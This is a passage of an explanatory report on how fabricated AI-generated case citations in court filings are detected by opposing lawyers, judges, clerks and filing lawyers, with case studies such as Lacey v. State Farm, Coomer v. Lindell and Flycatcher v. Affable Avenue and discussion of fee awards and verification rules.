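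The defendants won the appeal anyway, which may help explain why their lawyers missed the fabricated citations. Several of the plaintiff's arguments failed for lack of evidence or legal authority, so a lawyer could answer them without reading the cited cases. The side that won in the lower court can also rely on that court's reasoning. These reasons don't excuse much, though, because Deutsche Bank had also won in the lower court and its lawyers found the invented cases.

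The *Noland* defendants might have won more easily if they had noticed the fabrications. Barago notes that the court thought the fabrications would have justified striking the plaintiff's brief or dismissing the appeal. The court instead addressed the plaintiff's arguments on the merits because the defendants had done so.

In *Landberg v. City of New York*, the plaintiff sued the city and a landowner over a fall on a sidewalk, and appealed after both won summary judgment. While preparing for argument, the judges noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases in the plaintiff's brief and ten others that it misrepresented. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* recounts that they asked the defendants' lawyers why neither had raised the problem. The city's lawyer answered that she had read the brief but had focused on the part relevant to the city.

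That is an understandable way to read a brief when two defendants have different defences, but if each lawyer checks only the pages about one client, nobody may check the cases on the shared points, and each may assume the other has done it. Something similar seems to have happened in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a federal case in New York. Two defendants noted in a joint reply that the plaintiff had cited nonexistent cases. According to Barago, a third defendant's reply did not mention them.

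The *Landberg* judges were not satisfied with the explanation. Judge Valerie Brathwaite Nelson told the lawyers that anyone who had read the brief and looked at the cases would have realized something was wrong. When the lawyers got up to leave, Judge Hector LaSalle ordered them to sit back down and said it was saddening that the other side had not checked.

Judges have made similar complaints elsewhere:

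- In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, decided in July 2025, the plaintiff's lawyer filed fictitious citations in response to the city's request to dismiss the suit. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* (2025) shows that the court identified them. According to Bloomberg Government, the only real case in the brief was one that the opposing lawyers had supplied, so a lookup of almost any other citation should have exposed the problem. The court urged all parties to be more diligent about flagging such errors.
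- In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota case from November 2025, a lawyer had not checked the opponent's citations, which turned out to be to nonexistent cases. The court called this "troubling", as ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports, and objected to being "the last line of defense".
- In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, roughly half of the cases in the petitioner's brief did not exist or were falsely labelled as Seventh Circuit decisions. The Seventh Circuit's judges asked the government's lawyer at oral argument whether the government should have noticed. They indicated that it could have been more diligent, and that its own brief would have been stronger if it had addressed the fabrications.

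Perez-Castillo's lawyer had to pay $5,000. Two months earlier, in *Dec v. Mullin*, the same court had written that the opposing lawyers' failure to catch invented citations "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

Old habits probably explain some of these misses. Bob Ambrogi, who writes LawNext, says that before generative AI, lawyers could fairly safely assume that a case cited by an opponent existed. Thomas Wilkinson, a Philadelphia lawyer who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that lawyers may have double-checked only citations that seemed odd or supported an unusual point. That was sensible until chatbots could invent cases for routine propositions. Some opponents may also be poorly placed to complain. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides had to ask permission to correct their own papers.

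Some of these lawyers may have noticed the fabrications and kept quiet. A lawyer who expects to win may not want to spend a client's money on a side dispute. Unless a judge asks, outsiders can't tell whether a lawyer kept quiet or didn't notice. All of these misses are on record because someone else, usually the court, caught the fabrication, so these cases can't show how often opposing lawyers miss one.

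### Checking without Westlaw or Lexis

Some opposing lawyers would check citations but lack the access to do so. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* explains that when a citation gives only a Westlaw number, a person without a subscription can't even be sure the decision exists. In a quick look at recent entries in Charlotin's database, most of the filings with fabricated citations included at least one fake Westlaw-only citation.

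These filings usually also contain invented citations to printed reporters, which anyone can look up for free. Finding one warns the reader that other citations may be fake, but the reader still can't tell which of the Westlaw citations are, and so can't flag them for the court or decide which decisions are worth paying for. This is hardest on people without lawyers and on small practices.

Practice Source proposes that Westlaw and Lexis offer a free way to confirm that a citation is real, or that courts require anyone who cites an unpublished case to attach a copy. The federal appeals courts already require copies of some unpublished decisions. Such a rule worked well in *Allbaugh*, where the university could object that the copy was missing. Someone who can't search Westlaw could make the same objection. A filer could still attach an invented decision, as Mata's side did when the court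 ordered copies in *Mata v. Avianca*, but the text may reveal that the decision is fake.

### Who pays for the checking?

Looking up a case is quick, but proving to a judge that a brief is full of false material takes much longer, and the opposing side pays for that work first. Jakes's lawyers reported spending 140 hours on Blackburn's fabrications. In *Jordan*, the children's lawyer spent 59.5 hours that he could not bill to a client, because his fee was a share of whatever the children recovered. Cushing observed that the hours came at the lawyer's own expense and that of his other clients.

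Courts can make the filing lawyer reimburse these costs, and the awards vary widely. In August 2025 a federal judge in Michigan awarded $1,485 for time spent responding to fake quotations, according to *Chatbots Are ‘Word Guessers,’ Judge Says In Sanctioning Attorneys $1,485* (Mealey's, 2025). Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders, lists one that required two firms to pay $11,747.95 each towards the opposing side's fees and costs. NYSBA puts the apparent record at $95,000, in a family's dispute over an Oregon winery. Bloomberg Government attributes the largest payments to opposing lawyers realizing they can ask for compensation.

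Opposing lawyers had documented the false material in both *Jordan* and *Jakes*, but they were awarded very different amounts. In *Jordan*, Cushing allowed every hour at $1,000, for a total of $59,500. Jakes's lawyers asked for more than $76,000, or roughly $540 an hour, and got $5,000. Goldberg Segalla had about 440 lawyers and had agreed to pay reasonable fees. ChurchLeaders' *TD Jakes' Legal Team Recoups Only a Portion of Fees* reports that Blackburn practised alone and sometimes represented people who could not afford a lawyer. Stickman let him pay in monthly instalments of $500. The legal basis also differed. The Illinois rule expressly allows an order for the other side's reasonable expenses, whereas Stickman, quoted in AllHipHop's *How AI Tools Wrecked T.D. Jakes' Opponent's Legal Strategy In $6M Battle*, stressed that the main purpose of federal Rule 11 is "to deter, not to compensate".

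Opponents who did not find the fabrications themselves have not always recovered their fees. The *Noland* court warned the plaintiff's lawyer that he might have to pay the defendants' fees, but it instead fined him $10,000, payable to the court, and gave the defendants nothing because they had not alerted it to the fabrications. In *Jimenez-Fogarty*, the third defendant asked for fees after the other two had exposed the nonexistent cases. The judge refused, partly because there was no evidence of how many hours that defendant's lawyer had spent on the fake cases.

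In the *Whiting* appeals, the Sixth Circuit judges noticed the false citations themselves and counted more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. The opponents still got their fees, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

| Case | Who raised the false material | Payment to the opposing side |
|---|---|---|
| *Jordan* (Illinois) | Opponent | $59,500, for 59.5 hours |
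| *Williams v. Honl* (Oregon) | Opponent | Just over $8,000 |
| *Jakes* (Pennsylvania) | Opponent and judge | $5,000 of more than $76,000 requested |
| *Whiting* (Sixth Circuit) | Court | Fees |
| *Jimenez-Fogarty* (New York) | Two of the defendants | Nothing for a third defendant |
| *Noland* (California) | Court | Nothing |

The refusal of fees in *Jimenez-Fogarty* is easy to justify, since a lawyer who did nothing about the fabrications has no bill for dealing with them. The refusal in *Noland* is harder to justify because the court found the whole appeal frivolous, and the defendants had to pay lawyers to answer it whether or not anyone noticed the invented quotations. Denying them any fees looks more like a penalty for inattention, even if the court did not call it that.

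### Is there a duty to check the other side's citations?

Several judges now write as if lawyers had a duty to check the other side's citations and report fabricated ones. The *Nuvola* court said that lawyers must respond to each other's arguments, which includes "a basic cite-check" of the other side's cases. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a federal court in Mississippi faulted the defence for not reporting the plaintiff's hallucinated citations and said it expected all parties to flag misuse of AI. Brathwaite Nelson told the lawyers in *Landberg* that alerting the court was their responsibility too.

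April Dawson, an associate dean at North Carolina Central University School of Law, has tracked these rulings since *Noland* and largely agrees with the judges. She told ABA Journal that lawyers owe their clients zealous advocacy, which includes carefully reading the cases an opponent relies on. Anyone who does that should discover any cases that do not exist. Barago reaches much the same conclusion from the ethical rule requiring lawyers to be diligent.

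Wilkinson objects to punishing lawyers who miss an opponent's fabricated citations, and calls it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own papers are accurate. The wording of the main rules on honesty in court supports him, because they apply to lawyers who sign a filing or make a false statement themselves. Rule 11 covers the person who presents a paper, and even Castel's stern opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* describes lawyers as gatekeepers for the accuracy of "their filings". But Wilkinson does not defend lawyers who skip the check. He accepts that judges now expect more, and that a lawyer who disappoints them may not get the relief the client wants.

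Dawson and Wilkinson disagree mainly about what should happen to a lawyer who isn't careful, and less about what being careful requires. Courts have mostly ruled in line with Wilkinson's view. The *Nuvola* court declined to sanction the lawyer who had missed the fabrications, because he had not cited any nonexistent cases himself. The court in *Torres Campos v. Munoz* went further and found that a client had lost the right to complain about fake cases, but that client's own lawyer had copied them into a proposed order.

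According to the UIC Law Library, lawyers must report another lawyer's substantial misconduct if they know of it, but they have no duty to investigate every filing. This is probably the most accurate account of the existing rules. A lawyer who looks up the cases and finds a fake may have to report it, which creates an awkward incentive not to look.

A general duty to check would remove that incentive, but it would also make an innocent client pay for the other side's carelessness. An opponent without Westlaw or Lexis could find the duty impossible to fulfil. Fee awards seem a better way to encourage checking, because they reward the lawyer who checks and charge the person who filed the false citation. They work best against a firm like Goldberg Segalla. Most people who file fabricated citations have no lawyer, and an opponent who wins fees from one of them may have trouble collecting.

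## How do judges and their clerks catch fabricated citations?

Judges and law clerks look up citations mainly to find law for their rulings, so they can discover that a case is invented even without suspecting it beforehand.

### Checks during ordinary reading

In many American chambers, a law clerk reads the briefs first and writes a memorandum or a draft ruling for the judge. The clerk has to look up the cited cases to see whether they support the arguments, and won't be able to find a fabricated one.

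A judge or clerk seems to have caught the fabricated citations in an Arizona Social Security case. The claimant's lawyer filed an opening brief on 27 May 2025, and the agency responded on 12 June. In August, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona (2025) wrote that it had discovered the problem during its own review of the opening brief. Most of the cases cited in the brief did not exist or did not match the lawyer's description of them. In Delaware, a federal court discovered AI-generated authorities in a 2025 brief, and a magistrate judge sanctioned two lawyers in November 2026, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

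Proving that a case is fake can take several searches. In *TQJ LLC v Jennifer Esquivel et al*, the court looked up the citation for *Muller v. Triborough Bridge* and found a criminal case, *United States v. De La Paz*. The real *Muller v. Triborough Bridge* dated from 1942 and had nothing to do with the motion. For *Steele v. County of San Mateo*, the court found no case under either the Westlaw number or the name, and the closest match for the quotation was in a case from northern Ohio.

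The fabricated cases in *Benjamin v. Costco*, a federal case in the Eastern District of New York, were in a reply brief, where chambers may be the only check. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) explains that the plaintiff's lawyer had used the AI tool ChatOn for the reply. Bloomberg Government reports that Magistrate Judge Lee Dunst found that five of the cited cases did not exist and imposed a sanction in April 2025. The sanction was $1,000, according to Mealey's *Court Issues $1,000 Sanction For AI Cites, Says Apologies Not Enough* (2025). None of these accounts explains why Dunst looked the cases up. The lawyer's opening brief had cited authentic cases, so unfamiliar ones in the reply may have stood out.

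A judge also can't count on one side to catch the other's fabricated citations when both have used AI. *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* (Amir, 2026) describes a judge who removed lawyers after finding that both sides had used AI to argue.

### *Lacey v. State Farm*

Jacquelyn Lacey sued the insurer State Farm over its handling of a claim, and the two sides disagreed about which internal documents the company could withhold as privileged. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle the dispute on its behalf. On 7 April 2025 he asked both sides for supplemental briefs. His sanctions order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) describes what followed almost hour by hour.

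Two law firms represented Lacey. Trent Copeland, of Ellis George, used several AI tools to generate an outline for the brief and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who put its research into the brief. They didn't know the outline came from AI and didn't ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations.

Wilner received the brief at about noon on 14 April. Its authorities persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, so he looked them up on Westlaw. The brief's long quotation from *National Steel Products*, a real California decision, strongly supported Lacey's position, but the quotation does not appear in the decision. He searched for another helpful case, *Booth v. Allstate*, by its citation and by the parties' names, and could not find it.

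Just after 4 pm he emailed the lawyers and asked them to check both. At about the same time they filed a second version of the brief, supposedly to fix the placement of some screenshots. It still cited *Booth*, and the false quotation now contained garbled typing. They submitted a third version without either reference at about 6 pm. An associate at K&L Gates told Wilner that the lawyers had included the two references inadvertently. In place of *Booth*, the new version cited an Arizona Supreme Court decision to support a statement about California courts, and it still contained about half a dozen errors from the AI outline.

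Wilner had checked only the cases that interested him, and the lawyers had fixed only the errors he found. Their explanation did not satisfy him, and the next day he issued an order to show cause. He demanded sworn statements about who was responsible and whether anyone had used AI. He also ordered one of the senior lawyers to personally check every citation and quotation in the first version of the brief. The answers revealed the use of an AI-generated outline. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist.

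Wilner concluded that the two firms had together acted in a way "tantamount to bad faith", and he suggested that resubmitting the defective brief was the worst part. He struck all versions of the brief and refused to order State Farm to hand over any of the disputed documents. The firms also had to pay State Farm $31,100, of which $26,100 covered the fees it had advanced for Wilner's work on the matter and $5,000 was for its lawyers' work. He did not penalize any lawyer individually.

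Wilner caught the fabricated citations in about four hours because he wanted to read the decisions. The opponent could not have warned him in time, because both sides filed their briefs simultaneously. Reading the brief for suspicious statements of law would not have helped much either, since Wilner noted that the invented material was not far wrong about the law. He wrote that he had almost included it in a judicial order.

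### What makes a judge suspicious

Some filings contain visible signs of AI use. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), an appeal against a prison sentence, the first clue was the opening brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, the company behind Westlaw. When the judges then reviewed the arguments, they found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. The reply brief repeated two of them.

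The brief in *Farris* cited no invented cases, but it attributed false quotations to real authorities. It also said the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. On 23 February 2026 the court ordered the lawyer, Steven Howe, to supply a Westlaw or Lexis copy of every authority he had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs. Howe admitted that a staff member had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to create the first draft, which he then worked on for six hours without properly checking it. The court removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. The client had to wait for a new lawyer to start the briefs again.

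In British Columbia, the Geismayrs wanted approval for alterations to their property and cited ten decisions, nine of which did not exist. They listed the source as a "Conversation with Copilot", Microsoft's chatbot.

Judges also have an advantage when a brief misrepresents their own court's opinions. Two of the false quotations in *Farris* were attributed to earlier Sixth Circuit decisions. In the *Whiting* appeals, briefs repeatedly quoted the Sixth Circuit on when a claim is frivolous. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the decision they cited was about which local market should determine lawyers' fees. Dickerson's *Justices ask lawyer about ‘significant errors’ in AI filing* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the justices of West Virginia's Supreme Court confronted a lawyer about "fabricated" syllabus points, the numbered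 statements of law at the start of that court's opinions.

A Connecticut judge who was preparing a ruling on a default judgment could not find three cited cases, supposedly from her own district. In July 2025 she asked the lawyer whether the cause was AI "or some other failure of diligence or candor", according to Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'*.

Remembering their own court's decisions probably helps judges catch these fabrications. But lawyers cite the deciding court more than most others, so many fabricated citations would name it even if familiarity made no difference to detection.

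### Questions at a hearing

Judges often use a hearing to test a lawyer's explanation for a problem that chambers has already found. Eric Coomer sued Michael Lindell and two of his companies, FrankSpeech and My Pillow. On 25 February 2025, Lindell's lawyers filed a brief opposing Coomer's request to exclude some evidence from the trial. Judge Nina Wang raised the brief's errors 55 days later, at a conference on 21 April. Her order to show cause in *Coomer v. Lindell* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, identifies nearly thirty defective citations, including some to cases that do not exist. She had evidently checked the brief, or had someone check it, before the conference.

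Wang let Christopher Kachouroff, the lead lawyer, finish his argument before she asked about the citations. When she showed him a false quotation, he said he might have put quotation marks around a paraphrase by mistake. When she asked why a Kentucky decision was cited as a Colorado one, he said he had given the cite-checking to someone else, whom he later identified as his colleague Jennifer DeMaster. Wang then asked whether he would be surprised to learn that *Perkins v. Federal Fruit & Produce*, supposedly a 2019 appeals court decision, did not exist, and he said he would. He admitted using generative AI only when she asked him directly.

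The lawyers later claimed that they had filed an earlier draft by accident, and submitted what they called the correct version. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado examined this claim in its sanctions order of July 2025. At the conference, Wang had not asked about at least two of the errors in the filed brief, and those errors were still in the supposedly correct version. The first page of that version also named the court as the "District of Cite District". The final draft that the lawyers had emailed each other the day before filing was nearly identical to the filed brief and cited the same three nonexistent cases. Wang ordered Kachouroff and his firm to pay $3,000, and DeMaster to pay another $3,000.

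Wang does not explain in either order what prompted her chambers to check the citations. Coomer's lawyers had filed a reply on 7 March, and she does not mention whether they had pointed out any of the errors. *Coomer* therefore clearly shows a judge confronting a lawyer with false citations, but it is weaker evidence that her chambers noticed them first.

In the 2024 Australian case *Dayal*, the false citations first appeared at the hearing, when a solicitor handed the judge a list of authorities. Neither the judge nor her associates, who do much the same work as American law clerks, could find the cases afterwards. The opponent had hardly any time to check a list submitted during the hearing, so the judge and her associates were the first with a realistic chance to check it.

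### An opponent's catch and a court's catch in England

England's High Court of Justice considered two sets of false citations together in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). The opposing side noticed the first set. Frederick Ayinde had challenged Haringey council's failure to give him temporary accommodation, and his barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five cases that do not exist. The reference she gave for one of them, *El Gendi*, belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates. On 4 February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote to Ayinde's solicitor that he could not find the five cases. Two weeks later, after a barrister had helped with the search, he wrote again to say that they did not exist. The council had therefore already identified the false citations when a judge heard its request for costs in April. The judge ordered Forey and the law centre that had instructed her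 to pay £2,000 each.

In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. Both sides agreed that one of his applications did not need a hearing, so Mrs Justice Dias decided it on the papers. She dismissed it on 9 May 2025 and attached a schedule prepared by one of the court's judicial assistants. It listed 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that do not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the quotations attributed to them or had nothing to do with the application. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking.

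One of the invented decisions was attributed to Dias herself. She would have been well placed to recognise it as false, but the judgment doesn't record whether she or the assistant first became suspicious, or whether the bank's lawyers had complained. The assistant clearly did the systematic check, possibly because the judge asked for it after noticing something odd.

The judgment's appendix describes an earlier English case, *Harber*, in which a tax tribunal checked the citations itself. A taxpayer without a lawyer relied on nine decisions, supposedly from the same tribunal, but the tribunal's members could not find any of them on its website or elsewhere. When she asked how they could be sure that the tax authority's cases were genuine, they answered that the authority had supplied a full copy of each.

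Opponents outside the United States catch fabrications too. In *Bandla*, the regulator for English solicitors pointed out nonexistent cases well before the hearing, and in New Zealand's *Wikeley*, the other side's lawyer alerted the court to fabricated citations. These cases are too few to show whether English or Commonwealth judges rely on opponents more or less than American judges do.

### Did a clerk or a judge find it?

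American judges seldom state in their rulings whether they or their clerks searched for the citations. A law clerk's research normally goes out under the judge's name, and the usual wording covers both of them. Of five American decisions that describe the court's own searches, three (*Coomer*, *TQJ* and the Arizona case) refer to "the Court", *Farris* uses "we", and only *Lacey* has a judge writing "I". Five decisions are too few to estimate how common each wording is in American courts, and nobody appears to have counted the wording in a larger set.

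| Case | Who searched, as the ruling or report puts it | What prompted the check | What turned out to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* | The special master | Interest in helpful cases | About 9 of 27 citations |
| *Coomer* | "The Court" | Not explained | Nearly 30 citations |
| *Benjamin* | The magistrate judge | Not explained | 5 cases |
| *Farris* | "We" | File name, then ordinary review | 3 quotations |
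| *Al-Haroun* | A judicial assistant | Not explained | 18 of 45 cited cases nonexistent, many others misused |
| *Dayal* | The judge and her associates | A list handed up at a hearing | Cases on the list |

The vague wording matters for predicting which courts will miss fabrications, though not for comparing judges with opposing lawyers. If law clerks do most of the checking, a judge who has no clerk, or shares one with several colleagues, will presumably catch fewer fabrications. If judges do most of it because a cited case interests them, as in *Lacey*, adding clerks would help less.

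### Is this the court's job?

Judges have complained that they are badly placed to do this work. In *Elizondo*, the Texas case, Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo called her division's docket one of the busiest in the nation and wrote that it had "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations. Dunst objected that he had to survey the case law on lawyers' misuse of AI instead of resolving a routine procedural matter. The Sixth Circuit wrote in *Farris* that the investigation had used significant judicial resources and delayed a criminal appeal.

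Wilner charged for his time in *Lacey*, so the case gives a rough price for the work. The $26,100 covered reading the different versions, writing several orders, holding a hearing and deciding on the sanctions. An ordinary judge would have spent that time without billing anyone, and other cases would have waited.

But looking up authorities has always been part of judging. Lawyers were misreading cases, exaggerating them and citing overruled ones long before chatbots. A judge who relies on a precedent may affect the rights of people outside the lawsuit, so someone in chambers ought to read it whether or not the opponent has objected. Wilner opened *National Steel* to learn what the decision said, and had good reason to do so even if every citation was genuine.

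Dias would probably agree that judges should read cited cases, but she put more weight on trust. She wrote that justice depends on courts being able to rely "without question" on the integrity of those who appear before them. That can't mean judges should never open a cited case, but it is a fair objection to making them assume that each citation may be invented, because proving that a case doesn't exist anywhere takes more effort than reading a case for what it says.

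The judges have better grounds to complain about the work that follows a discovery than about the first lookup. Wilner needed only part of an afternoon to find two problems, and most of the work he charged for came later. Dunst also objected to having to research sanctions. It seems reasonable to expect chambers to open every case that a ruling will rely on and, once one citation proves false, to leave checking the rest of the brief to the people who filed it. Wilner and the Sixth Circuit did much of this when they ordered the lawyers to recheck their own authorities. But a court can't safely accept the answers without some checking, since the lawyers in *Coomer* offered a corrected brief that still contained errors.

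This division of labour works less well when a self-represented litigant filed the brief, as in most recorded cases. Someone who doesn't know where to find court decisions may not be able to do the second check, in which case chambers or the opponent has to do it.

### Automatic checkers and new rules for filers

Software could do the first lookup for every citation as soon as a document arrives. Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson have studied automatic verification as a way to reduce the burden on courts. But as of late 2026, no court appears to have announced using such software on incoming filings.

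The available tools are not designed specifically for judges or their clerks. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) presents a program that helps lawyers verify their work. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project that anyone can use. A law clerk could use them too, and some may already do so without mentioning it in a ruling. Their usefulness to a clerk would depend on how many fabrications they miss and how many genuine cases they flag.

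Courts have told filers to check their own citations. In June 2026 Connecticut's state judges required lawyers and self-represented litigants to independently verify every citation that generative AI produces for them. Violators could lose their cases, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that in November the Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to require human review of all filings prepared with AI. Some New York judges also make filers disclose that they used AI, according to Greenberg Traurig.

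Disclosure could help chambers decide which briefs to check first. But a lawyer who doesn't check citations may not file a disclosure either, and chambers could then give that brief less attention than it needs. The duty to verify adds little to what Rule 11 already requires of lawyers in federal court.

A fine doesn't always stop lawyers from mis-citing cases. In March 2026, eight months after sanctioning Kachouroff and DeMaster, Wang found that their side had again mis-cited a case and wrongly presented a principle as binding Tenth Circuit law. She ordered the two lawyers and FrankSpeech to show cause why they should not pay $5,000. She wrote that her earlier warnings and sanctions appeared to have had "little, if any, remedial impact", The Volokh Conspiracy reports.

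## Do filing lawyers ever catch the error themselves, and what do they do once told?

Filing lawyers sometimes find a fabricated citation in their own papers before anyone complains, but these catches are rarely recorded. In most corrections that courts and journalists have described in detail, someone else had already pointed out the problem. The filing lawyer can then check again, with a list of suspect citations and a strong reason to be thorough, but some still get it wrong.

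### Correcting an error before anyone complains

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm corrected their own table of authorities without prompting after noticing that it listed three of the invented cases. The example is unusual because everyone involved already knew those cases were fake, and Castel was already writing an opinion about them in which he could mention the slip.

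If a lawyer finds and corrects an invented case, the judge would ordinarily have no reason to write about it. New York's professional rules forbid lawyers to knowingly leave a false statement of material law uncorrected, as Judge Katherine Polk Failla points out in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026). A lawyer who discovers an invented case after filing can comply by submitting a corrected brief or a notice of errata (a list of corrections). The judge then reads the corrected version and has nothing to decide about the old one. If the correction comes early, the opponent has lost little time and has few fees to claim. The notice may not mention AI, so even a researcher who reads the whole docket could mistake an invented case for a typing error.

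It is hard to find these corrections in the databases because they contain little about how lawyers explained themselves. For 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, reporters had to find and buy the lawyers' own filings from federal and state record systems. Many of those filings were responses to orders to show cause, so a court had already confronted the lawyers who filed them.

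Lawyers could therefore be correcting their own errors far more often than the record shows. But a lawyer who did not look up the cases before filing has little reason to reread the brief until the other side responds to it.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's letter

Sullivan & Cromwell learned from an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, about the hallucinations in its motion that it reported to a New York bankruptcy judge on 18 April 2026. Sullivan & Cromwell represented the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, and Boies Schiller represented debtors opposing them. Legal Cheek, a British legal news site, dates the motion to 9 April and reports that Boies Schiller told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

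Andrew Dietderich, the partner who wrote the letter, learned of the errors on a Thursday, a week after the filing, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026). He called Boies Schiller the next day to thank the firm and apologize, Insurance Journal (2026) reports, and wrote to the judge that Saturday.

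The firm has more than 900 lawyers and already had rules against this. They must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything". Dietderich wrote that the people preparing the motion had not followed the AI policy, and that a separate review of the citations had also missed the errors.

After the warning, the firm rechecked everything it had filed in the matter, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. Outside the emergency motion, it found only clerical or non-substantive errors, and it attributed none of those to AI. Above the Law found that the letter's schedule lists roughly 40 corrections to the motion and several other papers, fixing errors such as wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that do not appear in the cited cases. The firm evidently could have caught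 the false citations before filing if someone had checked the motion this carefully.

Earlier in 2026, Boies Schiller itself apologized to a federal judge in Washington state for hallucinated content in a proposed class action against Amazon. A lawyer at its co-counsel, Just Food Law, had used generative AI, and Boies Schiller had not caught the error. Different lawyers may have worked on the two matters, so the comparison proves little. But lawyers may trust a colleague's draft more than an opponent's brief, which they read looking for weaknesses.

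No court appears to have sanctioned Sullivan & Cromwell over the motion. A letter and a corrected motion alone would not qualify for Charlotin's database. The episode became famous because of the firm's name, and a similar letter from a little-known firm might have gone unnoticed outside the case.

### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

Steven Feldman, a lawyer in a trademark suit in Manhattan's federal court, kept filing false citations despite repeated warnings. The toy company Flycatcher had sued his client, Affable Avenue, and many others. On 20 June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims against Affable. Another defendant, Top Experience, filed its own motion to dismiss the same day.

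Top's lawyer, Joel MacMull, read Affable's brief and emailed Affable's lawyer a list of the faulty citations on 22 June. At least 13 of the cases did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the quotations attributed to them. The brief also had both an "Introduction" and a largely duplicate "Preliminary Statement", which added to MacMull's suspicion that a language model had written it.

NYSBA credits "opposing counsel" with this discovery, but MacMull represented a co-defendant who wanted the same complaint dismissed. Anyone counting who caught these errors from summaries of the case would wrongly list him as opposing counsel. Failla does not explain why MacMull checked the brief. He may have wanted to see how another defendant argued the same motion.

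MacMull asked Affable's lawyer to withdraw the brief and explain himself to the court by 5 pm the next day. The lawyer replied that he had been "unable to verify certain citations", particularly during his final revisions, because he had given up a database subscription. By his own account, he knew before filing that he could not confirm some of his cases. He asked MacMull to check a new draft for him, and MacMull refused. On 24 June the lawyer falsely claimed that he had already notified the court. MacMull notified it himself two days later.

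Failla ordered the lawyer to show cause why she should not sanction him and strike the brief. He answered a day late, comparing lawyers to the scribes of Ashurbanipal's ancient libraries and saying he had taken "comprehensive corrective action" within 24 hours. He also included a quotation that he attributed to Castel's opinion in *Mata* but that came from an article on the website of Goldberg Segalla, the firm in the Chicago lead-paint case. Failla's chambers caught this error. The lawyer's next letter began with a nine-line run-on sentence, and the contrast with the florid earlier filing led Failla to examine both more closely.

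On 18 July she refused to let him replace the original brief and told him that all lawyers must know how to verify a case. Three weeks later he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.*, with references to an appeals court decision and a trial court decision, neither of which exists. MacMull caught this too. The lawyer had meant to cite a New York decision involving a law firm called Himmelstein, which he had cited in an earlier letter to the court. He called the mistake a clerical error and sent a screenshot of a Google Scholar search as proof that the case was real. The screenshot showed a case with a similar name, a different citation and an unrelated subject.

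At a hearing on 22 August, Failla put him under oath. He said he had run the first brief through three rounds of AI review and admitted he had not fully checked the citations himself. When she remarked that a quarter of his cases were hallucinations, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

Failla struck Affable's motion papers on 5 February 2026 and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defences. Judges in her circuit weigh five factors before ending a case this way, including whether and when the lawyer corrected the misconduct. She found that Affable's lawyer never had. Affable bore the heaviest penalty, because the law generally binds parties to what their lawyers do. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, Failla later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, and noted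 that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

Of the 230 days between the brief and the default judgment, detection took two.

### How other lawyers responded to a warning

Other lawyers besides Affable's have responded to complaints about fake cases by citing more fake cases. In the *LeTennier* foreclosure appeal, the borrower's lawyer first described the nonexistent cases as citation or formatting errors. His reply brief acknowledged "a serious error" but cited more fictitious cases, and at oral argument he pointed out that 90% of his citations were accurate. Perez (2025), in *NY State Court Sanctions Atty For Doubling Down On AI*, reports on another lawyer who defended his conduct with more hallucinated material.

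Other lawyers removed the false citations without admitting anything. In the Oregon winery dispute, three briefs contained 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. After the defendants' lawyers flagged them, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Brigandi, removed the false material and refiled the argument. The judge called this an attempted cover-up, according to ABA Journal, and found no evidence that Brigandi had checked the new version, which still misstated the law. A revised brief can look like a correction when the lawyer has only deleted the errors the other side found.

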